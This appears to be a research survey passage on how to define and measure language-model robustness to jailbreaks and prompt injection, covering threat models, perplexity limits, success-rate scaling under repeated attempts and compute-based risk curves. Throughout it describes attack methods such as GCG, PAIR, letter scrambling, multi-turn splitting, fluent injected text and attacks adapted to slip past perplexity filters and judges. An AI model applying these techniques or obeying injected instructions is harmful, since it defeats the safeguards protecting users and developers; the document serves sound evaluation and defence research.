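| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 35.1 | 73.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.6 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.6 | 99.0 |

On each of the ten models, at least one attack succeeded on 64 percent or more of the requests. An attacker who tried all thirteen attacks on each request would presumably succeed more often. Newer models may well resist these attacks, but the claim covers every string, so thirteen failed attacks would not establish it.

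A safety requirement that covers every input cannot rank models if they all fail it. Image models can be compared by their robust accuracy at a fixed epsilon. If an attacker can type anything and keep trying, the corresponding score may be close to zero for all the chatbots being compared. The rates in the table differ because Xu and colleagues chose certain attacks and ran each for a limited time, so the rates depend on those attacks as much as on the models. The ranking also depends on the measure, since o1-mini has the lowest average rate but Gemini 2.0 Flash has the lowest rate under its most damaging attack. To get comparable scores, researchers have to narrow the requirement, for example by limiting how improbable the text can be or how much effort the attacker can make.

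Unlimited attacks also provide a check on tests of image classifiers. An attacker who can change a picture completely can replace it with a picture of something else, so the attack should always fool the classifier. If it fails, something is wrong with the test. Schwinn and colleagues note that this check does not work for language models. Automatic attacks with no limit on the text often fail even against models with no added defence, while patient people succeed. A low success rate can therefore mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak.

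Some rules that cover every input can be met, and even proved to hold. Suppose a program scans each reply and blocks any that contains a certain 16-digit card number. The system then never prints that number, whatever the input, and the proof needs no assumption about the model. But an attacker can ask for the digits in reverse order or spelled out as words. A rule against revealing the number in any form is much closer to what the developer wants, and no simple program can check it. Both rules cover the same inputs and differ only in which outputs they forbid.

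### The ball was a convention too

The ball used as the allowed set for images is imperfect, because it leaves out some changes that nobody would notice and includes others that make the label wrong. Rando and colleagues call it a proxy for visual similarity. They also raise the objection to their own position that researchers could define artificial problems for language models too, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length, but have largely preferred to study realistic attackers. On this view, the lack of an allowed set for language models is partly a choice.

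A rule that applies to every input makes it easier, in one respect, to choose which inputs a robustness claim covers. A ball around an image has to be small enough for the label to stay correct. If an output is forbidden everywhere, there is no label to preserve, so the claim can cover any set of texts. For example, one could claim that a chatbot refuses each of 200 listed requests even when an attacker appends up to 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that allows about 10⁹⁰ endings per request, and two laboratories would agree on which endings are allowed.

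A limit of 20 appended tokens would be arbitrary, but the argument researchers use to defend the norm ball applies here too. An attacker who can type anything can also append 20 tokens, so a model that fails this test is not robust to the stronger attacker. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a model is robust to that attacker.

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) list what a claim of safety on every input would have to specify, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the part of the user's message that the attacker controls, the number of tokens the attacker may change, and whether the attacker seeks one exact reply or any harmful one. They also warn that a defence built for a narrow threat model tends to fail once someone loosens that threat model. They show this with erase-and-check,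 a defence by Kumar and colleagues whose guarantee holds only if the safety filter recognises the original request as harmful. In less than a day, Schwinn and colleagues replaced the request with a vaguer one that the filter accepted and found added text that still drew a harmful answer from the model. This is one example, not a full evaluation, and it doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the altered prompt was outside the set the guarantee covered.

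Rando and colleagues conclude that how precise a paper needs to be depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to expose a real weakness can work with a vague notion of harm if the danger is clear and immediate. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrow, formal problems, and argue that researchers who can't make progress on those have little hope of solving the general problem. Schwinn and colleagues (2025) agree, but concede that narrow problems can mislead. Image defences that did well against norm-bounded changes failed against simple colour changes, and people, not automatic attacks, discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense gets past the safeguards of many chatbots.

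### Keeping the neighbourhood

The premise that no text distance can replace the norm ball is well supported for requirements that compare two texts, because small edits can reverse a text's meaning, attackers can exploit the mistakes of embedding models, and readers disagree about meaning. The premise is irrelevant to requirements that apply to every input, because they don't depend on distance. The premises about text distance and about missing starting texts therefore concern different claims, and neither alone shows that all claims about language models are ill-posed.

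One can also keep a text distance and be explicit about what it assumes. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, defines a neighbourhood as all texts within ε of a starting text, under a distance that the evaluator picks. The options are the number of substituted tokens (typically up to 5), edit distance, and cosine distance between sentence embeddings (typically 0.05 to 0.2). The robustness score R is the share of inputs for which the model's decision stays the same throughout the neighbourhood. Vulnerability, V, is the probability that an attack on a randomly chosen input produces an undesirable output. Maloyan proves that

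V ≤ 1 − R

under three assumptions. The model never gives an undesirable output on an unaltered input, the attack always stays inside the neighbourhood, and an attack can succeed only by changing the model's decision. The last follows from the first here, since an output that was acceptable before the attack and is undesirable after it must have changed.

If an attack succeeds on an input, the decision changes at some text inside the neighbourhood, so that input is not counted as robust in R. If 92 of 100 inputs keep their decision throughout the neighbourhood, attacks can succeed on at most 8 percent. If the model also misbehaves on 1 percent of unaltered inputs, the limit rises to 9 percent. These limits hold for the worst attack inside the neighbourhood as well as for an average one.

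To use the bound, an evaluator has to know R, which depends on the worst text in every neighbourhood. A certificate can only understate R, so the bound remains valid, but ordinary attacks overestimate R and underestimate V. The theorem also applies only to decisions, such as a label or a verdict. For free text, Maloyan measures how far a change to the prompt shifts next-token probabilities, but calls a similar bound for that score an open problem.

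Jailbreaks and prompt injection (placing instructions in material that a model will read) do not stay inside a small neighbourhood, as Maloyan acknowledges. For them he proposes an approximate relation,

V ≈ min{ 1, k × (1 − R + η)^α }

where η is the average probability that an attack leaves the neighbourhood, and k and α, which is at most 1, are constants fitted to known attacks. He presents this as a hypothesis whose constants can vary between families of models and attacks. It also gives R little influence in the cases that matter most. If every attack leaves the neighbourhood, η is 1 and the term in brackets lies between 1 and 2. With k = 0.4 and α = 1, a model with perfect local robustness would have a predicted vulnerability of 40 percent, and one whose R was 0.9 would have 44 percent. Nearly all of the prediction then comes from the fitted constants, which describe attacks that someone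 has already found.

### When harm depends on the input

In practice, evaluators test for forbidden help using a list of forbidden requests, so each test does begin with a text. But in the definition by Xu and colleagues, the judge uses the request only to know what the attacker wants. The attacker may type anything, so a rule against forbidden help still has no starting text that other inputs must be close to.

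The "please repeat" example casts doubt on whether harm is a property of the output alone. If a person pastes in technical instructions and the chatbot copies them out, the person has gained nothing. If the text is racist abuse, copying it out may be the whole harm, since the person can publish a screenshot. Translating the pasted text or correcting its errors falls between these cases, because the chatbot adds something. A developer worried about dangerous knowledge could forbid only help that goes beyond what the user has supplied. That rule would exclude the trivial success of getting the chatbot to repeat pasted instructions, but whether a reply broke it would depend on the input, though not on any distance between texts.

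Judging each reply separately can also miss harm. Rando and colleagues note that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. The attacker can then assemble the forbidden instructions from answers that may each be acceptable. To cover this case, a developer would have to apply the rule to a whole conversation, or to everything one person asks on several accounts that the developer may be unable to link.

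Some researchers argue that a rule about outputs should be easier to satisfy than a rule about pictures, because the model has to avoid only one kind of behaviour, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues report this view and doubt it, partly because the same knowledge can be expressed in many ways. The view has some merit, because a defender can look for harm by reading a reply, whereas a classifier's wrong label looks like any other label. Schwinn and colleagues cite strong results from programs that screen prompts and replies.

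Xu and colleagues tested a related defence, a classifier that reads a model's internal state while the model processes a prompt. On two open models, it reduced the success rate of eleven of the thirteen attacks by at least 96 percent. It reduced the success rate of the other two, a multi-turn attack and a multilingual one, by only 20 to 49 percent. Rando and colleagues warn that in the image work, detectors that relied on internal signals looked effective until someone designed new attacks against them.

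### Attackers limited by position

A chatbot user controls the whole user message, but other attackers control only part of what a model reads. Suppose a company's assistant answers employees' questions using documents from a shared folder, and an attacker can edit one document. The model reads the developer's instructions, the employee's question and the retrieved documents. The allowed set contains every input that matches the original everywhere except in that document, which may contain any text up to a certain length. This defines the set exactly, without a measure of similarity.

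Rando and colleagues count prompt injection among the unbounded problems. They argue that a standard artificial problem is inherently difficult to create because the injected text can be anything, almost any material a model reads can serve as an entry point, and the attack can extend over several turns. This is a fair description of prompt injection in general, but a particular product has specific entry points, and its developer can list them and state who can write to each.

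It is also easier to tell whether an attack succeeded than it is with harmful advice. The attacker often wants an agent (a model that can use tools such as email) to take a specific action, and a log shows whether it did. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that some test environments measure this precisely, although these environments are simulations and adding new tasks takes substantial resources.

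A threat model that limits the attacker's position still needs a rule for what the model should do. Suppose an assistant reads and pays invoices. If the supplier changes the amount from $400 to $450, the assistant should respond differently, so a rule that its behaviour must never depend on the document would make it useless. If the invoice tells the assistant to forward the company's customer list, it should ignore the instruction. A changed bank account number could be a genuine update or a fraud, and the text alone may not show which. A workable rule would restrict the assistant's actions by letting it pay only accounts that an employee has approved, whatever the invoice contains. The software around the model can enforce this rule for every possible document.

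Maloyan's experiments involve an attacker of this kind. Developers often use a language model to grade other models' answers, and someone who writes one of the answers can try to manipulate the grade. The attacker controls only that answer in the grader's input and succeeds if the verdict changes. An automatic search that mutated and paraphrased the inserted text succeeded in up to 73.8 percent of cases against Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. A majority vote of seven different models reduced this to 19.3 percent.

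Maloyan separates answers that give the grader a direct command from answers that shift the verdict through their content. A direct command is plainly an attack. The second kind can be hard to distinguish from a persuasive answer, which the grader should perhaps reward. An evaluator can therefore know exactly which part of the input the attacker controls and still be unsure whether a changed verdict is a failure.

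### Who decides what counts as harm

A robustness claim can be unclear about which inputs it covers or which outputs count as failures.

| Claim | Exact set of inputs? | Exact test of failure? |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier keeps its label if no pixel value changes by more than 8/255 | yes | yes |
| A model gives the same multiple-choice answer to every paraphrase of a question | no | yes |
| A chatbot gives no harmful help, whatever anyone types | yes | no |
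| A chatbot gives no harmful help in reply to any paraphrase of a listed request | no | no |
| An assistant pays only approved accounts, whatever the invoice contains | yes | yes |

In work on jailbreaks, much of the apparent confusion about the allowed set comes from an unclear test of failure, which a text distance would not fix. Schwinn and colleagues point out that people disagree about what is harmful, depending on their culture and values, and that many replies fall between a refusal and real help, such as a willing but incorrect answer. Some benchmarks also combine several kinds of harm in one score. If one of them is copying copyrighted text, a model never trained to refuse such requests looks less robust, although no attack has changed its behaviour.

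Early tests searched replies for standard phrases. Most researchers now ask another language model to judge. According to Rando and colleagues, many such judges count anything short of a refusal as a success, even if the reply is harmless. An attack can also fool the judge as well as the model under test. Schwinn and colleagues cite studies in which judges did only slightly better than random guessing. They also note that companies may update the commercial models used as judges, so that the same test later gives a different result. Human judges are imperfect too, because someone without expert knowledge can hardly tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

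A defence can also miss the same harmful replies as the judge used to evaluate it. Suppose that 500 of a model's 1,000 replies are harmful and that the judge recognises 400 of them. If a developer uses the same judge as an output filter, it blocks those 400. The evaluator then measures an attack success rate of zero, although 100 harmful replies still get through. Rando and colleagues describe this extreme case, in which the judge will by definition rate the defence as perfectly safe.

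Xu and colleagues propose checking a judge by comparing its attack success rate with the human annotators' rate. The two rates can be close even when the judge makes many errors. If annotators mark 30 of 100 replies as successful attacks and the judge marks 30 entirely different ones, the rates are equal but the verdicts conflict on 60 replies. Xu and colleagues also use Fleiss' kappa, which compares verdicts reply by reply and would be about −0.43 in this example, far worse than chance.

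Schwinn and colleagues suggest avoiding judges altogether by testing attacks on goals that a simple program can verify. An evaluator could test whether a model uses slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general, or measure how much an attack raises the probability of one chosen sentence. Schwinn and colleagues also propose training a model to withhold a key unless its input contains a hidden trigger. Evaluators then know that at least one successful input exists, so they can attribute a failed attack to the attack's weakness rather than the model's robustness. This restores a check that evaluators lost when they moved from images to text.

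An evaluator scoring such a test should count any input that makes the model reveal the key, whether or not it resembles the planted trigger. Maloyan reports results from the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 that support this rule. The organisers had planted hidden triggers in Pythia 1.4B, a small open model, and participants had full access to its weights. Searches found strings that produced the planted behaviour about 99 percent of the time, but recovered only about 17 percent of the true triggers, barely above a baseline method's 14 percent. An evaluator who counted only recovered triggers would have called the model fairly secure.

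## Limits on how unusual the attacker's text may be

When every model breaks a safety rule, researchers have to restrict which texts an attacker may use in order to compare the models. One proposal excludes the most improbable texts. This limit applies to the attacker's text alone, so researchers don't need a starting text or a judgement of whether two texts mean the same thing. A company that runs a chatbot can also enforce this limit because it sees every message, but it could not enforce a limit on edits because it doesn't see the text an attacker started from.

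### Perplexity and pairs of tokens

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. The model assigns each token a probability, given the tokens before it. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from 50 equally likely options.

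Any language model can supply the probabilities. One of the simplest is a bigram model, which looks only at the token immediately before and requires no neural network. It estimates the probability that token b follows token a by counting in a large collection of text:

P(b after a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a occurs)

If "opens" occurs a million times and "at" comes next in 20,000 of those cases, the probability is 1/50.

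If each word in "The shop opens at nine in the morning" is one token, the eight tokens form seven adjacent pairs, from "The shop" to "the morning". If every pair had a probability of 1/1,000, the perplexity would be (1,000⁷)^(1/7) = 1,000. Eight tokens picked at random might form pairs that hardly ever occur. If each of those pairs had a probability of 1/100,000,000, the perplexity would be 100 million.

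Because the formula takes a geometric mean, a window can contain a few very rare pairs and still get a moderate score. If two pairs have probability 1/100,000,000 and five have probability 1/1,000, the perplexity is 10^(31/7), or about 27,000. With three of the rare pairs and four of the others, it is about 139,000.

### A bound from a trillion tokens

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, turned this score into a threat model. They counted pairs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, Reddit posts, scientific papers and program code from Dolma, a public collection of training text. They then scored ten million eight-token windows of text left out of the counts and set the limit at 38,276, so that 99.9 percent of these windows scored below it. The attacker's message is in the allowed set if every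 eight-token window in it scores below the limit. In the worked example, the window with two rare pairs passes and the one with three does not.

Scoring short windows prevents the attacker from hiding a nonsensical string in a long, ordinary message. Suppose a message has 500 pairs, of which 20 in a row each have a probability of 1/100,000,000 and the rest 1/1,000. The whole message has a perplexity of about 1,600, but a window inside the string has a perplexity of 100 million.

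The threat model also fixes the rest of the attacker's situation:

- The attacker sends one message and receives one reply.
- The same system prompt, with safety instructions written for Llama 2, precedes every message. The attacker cannot remove it, change the formatting around the message or write the opening of the reply.
- The attacker may know the model's weights, although only one of the five attacks in the study needs them.

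Boreiko and colleagues record the attacker's computing cost as well.

They give several reasons for using counts instead of a neural model's perplexity. One table of counts can serve every model under test, whereas scoring text with the tested model itself would allow a different set of texts for each model. An evaluator can see which pair raised a score and which part of the collection that pair comes from. Looking up a count takes almost no computation. A neural model can also be fooled by adversarial examples, the weakness that Morris found in sentence encoders.

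They used token pairs because longer sequences worked less well. Most runs of five or six tokens are rare even in normal writing, so a limit loose enough to allow ordinary text also allows more nonsense than a limit on pairs does. They chose the window length by testing against 95 GCG strings, none of which passed with a window of eight tokens.

A long message is more likely to exceed the limit than a short one because it contains more windows. A message of 1,000 tokens contains 993, and if each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of exceeding the limit, 63 percent of such messages would fail. The true share is probably lower, since neighbouring windows overlap and rare pairs tend to cluster. Boreiko and colleagues confirmed the 99.9 percent figure on a separate set of instructions for chatbots, but these averaged only 30 tokens, so the figure may not hold for long messages.

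Pairs that never occur in the collection would have a probability of zero, so Boreiko and colleagues add one to every pair's count. If they do this in the textbook way, an unseen pair gets a higher probability when its first token is rare. The vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the additions raise the total for each first token by 32,000. An unseen pair then has a probability of about one in a hundred million if its first token occurs 100 million times, but one in 33,000 if its first token occurs only 1,000 times. Seven pairs of the second kind in a row would stay under the limit. This loophole is probably small, since few tokens can be that rare in a collection of a trillion.

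### Attacks that stay inside the bound

Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks with 300 harmful requests on ten open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. They also adapted each attack to the limit, mainly by making it discard candidate texts that exceeded it. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Type of attack | No bound | Same texts, with the bound | Attack adapted to the bound |
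|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes to a string inside a fixed template | 89 | 0 | 82 |
| Changes to a string, guided by the model's gradients (GCG) | 28 | 1 | 24 |
| A genetic algorithm evolves the prompt (AutoDAN) | 22 | 16 | 19 |
| A second language model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| A string built from the model's own likely continuations | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The 1 percent for GCG is the mean of the ten models' rates. The paper prints 0.09 as the average, which is their sum.

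The bound stops nearly all unadapted strings, so without adaptive attacks it would have looked like an excellent defence against the two strongest methods. When the attacks are adapted to the bound, the success rate of random search falls by only seven points on average, and that of GCG by four. Under a shared limit, random search still succeeds several times as often as the attacks that aim for fluent text, although researchers often dismiss attacks that produce odd strings as impractical because a filter could catch them.

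Results for individual models differ from the averages. The success rate of adapted random search falls from 82 to 63 percent on Llama 2 7B, the largest drop, but only from 97 to 96 percent on Llama 3.1 8B. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. However, strings found against Llama 2 7B also worked on much larger models of that period, including versions of GPT, though least often on the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

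A stricter limit blocks more attacks. In a smaller test with 50 requests, Boreiko and colleagues set the limit so that only 95 percent of ordinary windows passed, and random search struggled to exceed a 25 percent success rate on Llama 2 7B. But a filter that stops one ordinary window in twenty would reject many ordinary messages.

A text can stay under the limit and still look unnatural. One adapted string contains the words "people mention place daily life The to you", which mean nothing together even though no pair is rare enough to break the limit. On Llama 2 7B, the adapted strings had a median score of 36,045, just below the limit, compared with about 12 million for the unadapted ones. A reader would notice either kind at once, so this limit cannot replace a requirement that the text be unsuspicious.

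A filter based on a neural model would probably reject the adapted strings too. Their median score under Llama 2's probabilities was 56,338, and the limit for that model, again set to let 99.9 percent of ordinary text through, is 5,000. Boreiko and colleagues therefore adapted random search to the neural filter. The attack succeeded on 62 percent of 50 requests, the same rate as against the count-based filter, but needed about four and a half times as much computation. They conclude that the neural filter gives a false sense of security, because an attack that stopped for lack of computation can be mistaken for one that cannot work. They do not report a test that required text to pass both filters.

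### Fluent requests and unusual languages

The limit does not block harmful requests written in plain English. Only one of the 300 requests in the test exceeded it before any attack had altered them.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a neural perplexity filter on 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios. They also tried the prompts on six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. The filter flagged none of 3,000 records, but these were the same 100 prompts combined with six models and five thresholds. Still, the failure to detect any of 100 fluent prompts is a clear result, and the filter's inventors had warned that it fails on prompts that people write. Passing the filter did not mean that a prompt worked, since four of the six models refused all 100 without any defence.

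The threat model of Boreiko and colleagues allows only one message, which is a serious omission because it excludes attacks that unfold over a conversation. DeepSeek-R1 32B refused every single-message prompt from Pratap and colleagues. When they spread harmful requests over four polite turns, it gave harmful answers in 75.7 percent of conversations, even with a program monitoring them. Each turn was fluent, so a perplexity limit on every turn would presumably have changed little.

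An attacker who controls only a document that the model reads can also write fluently. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a test in which text planted in a calendar entry was meant to make Gemini 2.0 leak a passport number. Against a perplexity filter that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless texts, the best attack still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. One of the three attack methods produced strings of random tokens, but the other two produced natural language, which did not noticeably raise perplexity.

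The limit also excludes a good deal of honest text. Boreiko and colleagues translated the 300 requests and measured how many exceeded it:

| Language | Share over the limit |
|---|---|
| Finnish | 68.7% |
| Polish | 52.3% |
| French | 37.7% |
| German | 29.0% |
| Turkish | 17.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% |
| English | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Korean | 0% |

Dolma is officially an English collection, which explains the high rates. The zeros for Chinese and Korean may come from the tokeniser, which splits many of their characters into single bytes. The same pairs of bytes then recur constantly, regardless of the text's content.

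These rates affect what a robustness score covers. Hu and colleagues pointed out that translation is a known way past safeguards, but most Finnish requests are outside the allowed set, so complying with them does not lower a model's score. A company with Finnish customers could not run the filter, so its attackers would not face the limit. Code and scientific prose should pass the filter more often, because the counts include both. Serial numbers, long web addresses and the names of rare chemicals probably still produce pairs that hardly appear in the collection.

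Perplexity is also a poor measure of how much a text has changed. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". Reversing the meaning less than doubles the score, while a one-letter typo multiplies it by almost eight. This matters less for a rule against forbidden output, since the attacker does not have to preserve any meaning, but it shows that a tight limit would often reject text from people who make typos.

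Other papers measure perplexity in different ways. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that papers on attacks typically score text with the model under attack, while papers on defences tend to use one strong model throughout. *One Leak Away* (2025) scores whole prompts with the chat version of Llama 2 7B and treats a perplexity below 150 as natural. Boreiko and colleagues also scored whole messages with a Llama 2 model of that size, but needed a limit of 15,900 to let 99.9 percent of ordinary messages through. Describing an attack's text as "low-perplexity" is therefore not very informative without the scoring model, the stretch of text scored and the cutoff. If other researchers adopted the table of counts, it would standardise all three.

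### A likelihood limit on the model's replies

An evaluator can instead limit how improbable the reply may be. Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so one prompt can lead to many replies. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) hold the prompt fixed and ask whether any sufficiently likely reply is harmful. They call a program that determines this a jailbreak oracle. The matching attacker sends the same request repeatedly, hoping for a harmful reply.

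No single probability can serve as the limit, because longer replies are less probable. If each token has a probability of one half, a particular reply of 20 tokens has a probability of about one in a million, and one of 40 tokens about one in a trillion. Lin and colleagues therefore set the limit for a reply of n tokens at

τ(n) = ε × L(n)

where L(n) is the average probability of the first n tokens of a typical reply. This ε is a ratio of probabilities and has nothing to do with the radius of a norm ball. With ε = 1, a harmful reply counts only if it is at least as probable as a typical reply of its length. With ε = 10⁻⁴, it may be 10,000 times less probable.

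Their program first samples ten replies. If none is both harmful and likely enough, it spends up to ten minutes per prompt building replies token by token, extending the partial replies that a judge model rates most promising. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on 128 harmful requests.

| ε | Requests with a harmful reply | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 12.50% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 31 | 24.22% |
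| 10⁻⁸ | 40 | 31.25% |

At ε = 10⁻⁴, the share across eight models ran from 7 percent for Llama 2 7B to 95 percent for Vicuna 7B, so this test distinguishes between models. The search also finds harmful replies to more requests than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens, which found them for only 11.7 percent of the requests on Llama 3.1 8B.

A failed search proves much less than a successful one. On that model, at ε = 10⁻⁴, 31 of the 128 searches succeeded, 89 ran out of time, and only 8 went through all the replies they could reach within the limit and found nothing. Lin and colleagues therefore describe the program as a way to refute claims of safety, not to prove them. The rates also depend on the judge. Lin and colleagues chose theirs because it led to the most discoveries, and choosing this way may favour a lenient judge.

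They describe ε = 10⁻⁴ as covering harmful replies that might appear once in 10,000 generations, but the limit applies to one exact wording. If a typical 20-token reply has a probability of one in a million, ε = 10⁻⁴ admits wordings as rare as one in ten billion. The search can also miss common harmful replies. If half of a model's replies are harmful, spread evenly over ten million wordings, each wording has a probability of one in twenty million, and a search with ε = 1 would report nothing. To learn how often users will see harmful replies, an evaluator should sample replies and count the harmful ones, since the search is better suited to finding rare ones.

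The allowed set of replies also depends on the sampling rule. By default, Llama 3.1 8B draws from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to 90 percent. When Lin and colleagues made it draw from the 5, 10 or 20 most probable tokens instead, the share of requests with a harmful reply rose above 90 percent in each case. With a fixed number of tokens, the model can still draw improbable ones even when it is almost certain to refuse. A claim about likely replies therefore has to include the sampling rule.

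The fixed prompt can itself be an attack. When an automatic method wrote prompts to attack Qwen3 8B, the model's most probable reply was harmful for 13.28 percent of them, and the search found a harmful reply for 46.88 percent. Boreiko and colleagues tested their strongest attack using only the target model's most probable reply, so their success rates may likewise understate what an attacker could get by sending the same message repeatedly.

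## Robustness measured by the attacker's effort

A perplexity limit restricts which texts an attacker may send. Another substitute for a distance bound allows any text and measures how much effort a successful attack takes. Even if every model eventually fails, this measure distinguishes a model that fails after ten minutes from one that fails after a working day. The comparison depends on what the evaluator counts as effort and on who attacks.

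### Units of effort

Researchers use five main units, and each leaves something out.

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Messages sent to the model, or runs of the model | The attacker's own computing between queries |
| Wall time | Time on the clock | The hardware, and how many attempts run side by side |
| Floating-point operations (FLOPs) | Arithmetic steps, on any hardware | Human work; any model whose size is secret |
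| Expert hours | Time that skilled people spend | Their skill, their tools and their access to the system |
| Money | Usually the price of the queries | Usually the people |

*AdversariaLLM* (2025), an open-source toolbox of twelve attack algorithms, records the first three for every attack. Like Rando and colleagues, its developers see little use for a distance bound on text. They note that researchers have instead compared attacks under different budgets of queries, computing or time. No single unit is enough to compare attacks, because one that sends few messages may need a lot of computing to choose them.

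The toolbox also separates the effort of finding a prompt from the effort of sampling replies to it. Best-of-N, which keeps trying random scrambles of letters and capitals, needs almost no search but a lot of sampling. GCG, which uses gradients to search for odd strings, needs a lot of search but little sampling. Suppose one attack needs no search and succeeds on one attempt in 200, while another needs 10,000 queries to find a prompt that then works half the time. For a single harmful request, the expected totals are 200 and 10,002 queries. If the same prompt works equally well for 100 different requests, the totals are 20,000 and 10,200, so the second attack needs fewer queries.

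Faulty software can also make an attack look harder than it is. GCG searches over tokens, but some sequences of tokens can't arise from any typed text, because the tokeniser would merge neighbouring pieces differently. Earlier toolboxes checked only the added string for such sequences, while *AdversariaLLM* checks the whole conversation. In 94 percent of 3,000 GCG runs, it found unreachable sequences that the older check had missed. On some models, this and other corrections raised the measured success rate by up to 28 percent.

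### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.005, the chance of at least one success is 39 percent in 100 attempts, 92 percent in 500, and more than 99 percent in 1,000. The model and the attack are the same in each case, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

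An average success rate also does not show how the successes are spread across requests. Suppose 200 harmful requests have an average success rate of 0.5 percent per attempt. If every request has that rate, 500 attempts at each will succeed at least once on about 184 of them. If one request always succeeds and the other 199 never do, 500 attempts at each will succeed on only one.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate this spread from a small number of attempts. They assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N, the share of requests that remain unbroken then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). If ASR@n is the share broken within n attempts, the prediction for a larger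 number N is

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose that 100 attempts per request break 60 percent of the requests and that α is 0.5. The prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.316, or about 87 percent. Solving the same formula for N gives what Feng and colleagues call Budget@τ, the predicted number of attempts needed to break a share τ of the requests:

Budget@τ = n × ((1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ))^(1/α)

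In the example, breaking 95 percent of the requests would take 100 × 8², or 6,400 attempts per request. If α were 0.25, it would take 409,600. A small α means many requests have success probabilities close to zero, so the share of requests broken rises slowly with more attempts. Feng and colleagues write that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but this contradicts their formula and data.

They ran three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, using 159 harmful requests from the standard HarmBench test set and two automatic judges. To learn the true success rates, they made 10,000 attempts per request. From samples of 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A naive method that treats each request's observed rate as its true rate was off by 12.04 points, because it counts a request with no successes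 in the sample as unbreakable. A request with a true rate of 0.5 percent has a 61 percent chance of producing no success in 100 attempts.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. A model trained to write adversarial strings beat random letter scrambling on the first attempt against GPT-4.1 mini, but scrambling had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, scrambling had succeeded on 92.62 percent of the requests and the trained model on 75.16 percent, as scored by one of the judges. The fitted α was 0.37 for scrambling and 0.16 for the trained model, as expected from the formula.

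Predictions of Budget@τ were less exact. In three cases, Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict how many would be needed to break 95 percent of requests. They predicted 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The true numbers are close to 200, so the errors may well be larger for a model that needs 50,000 attempts.

The Beta curve also assumes that every request eventually succeeds if the attacker keeps trying, but one cannot tell from 100 failures whether a request would succeed rarely or never. Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula in which some share of requests is unbreakable. If that share is 10 percent, Budget@95% is infinite. The plain Beta model passed their tests of fit for nine of the twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, and the remaining errors tended to understate the risk. They tested only one set of requests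 and none of the most expensive frontier models.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 200, independently each time, it will report at least one success on 92 percent of requests after 500 attempts at each, even if the model never complies.

### Risk plotted against computing

Counting attempts ignores how much computing each one takes. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) instead measures every attack in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes roughly 2 × N × L operations. One step of GCG tests 128 candidate strings and computes a gradient, which by the paper's accounting takes about 50 times as much computing as generating one 250-token reply, yet a test with a fixed number of steps counts each as one step.

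A risk-compute curve shows how the share of requests an attack breaks grows with the computing it uses. The attack gets up to ten steps per request, and each step limit gives one point on the curve, made up of the average computing used per request so far and the share of requests broken. The summary figure is the amount of computing at which half of the requests are broken, written as "infinity" if that never happens within ten steps.

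They ran three attacks on 200 HarmBench requests: GCG, PAIR (in which a second language model rewrites the request) and one that picks at random from eight stock templates. One experiment followed Tulu 3 8B, an open model whose developers published a version from each stage of training. The table gives the share of requests broken after ten steps and the computation needed to break half of the requests, in trillions of operations (TFLOPs).

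| Training stage | Templates: broken | Templates: TFLOPs to half | GCG: broken | GCG: TFLOPs to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any instruction training | 100% | 9.2 | 100% | 59.3 |
| After training on example answers | 50% | 52.4 | 31% | never |
| After training on preferred answers | 67% | 40.9 | 52% | 521.2 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 90% | 25.7 | 54% | 503.6 |

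The model was hardest to break after the first stage of instruction training, and the later stages undid part of the protection. Success rates alone show this too, but measuring computation also shows how much the attacks differ in effort. After the last two stages, GCG needed roughly 13 to 20 times as much computation as the templates to break half of the requests.

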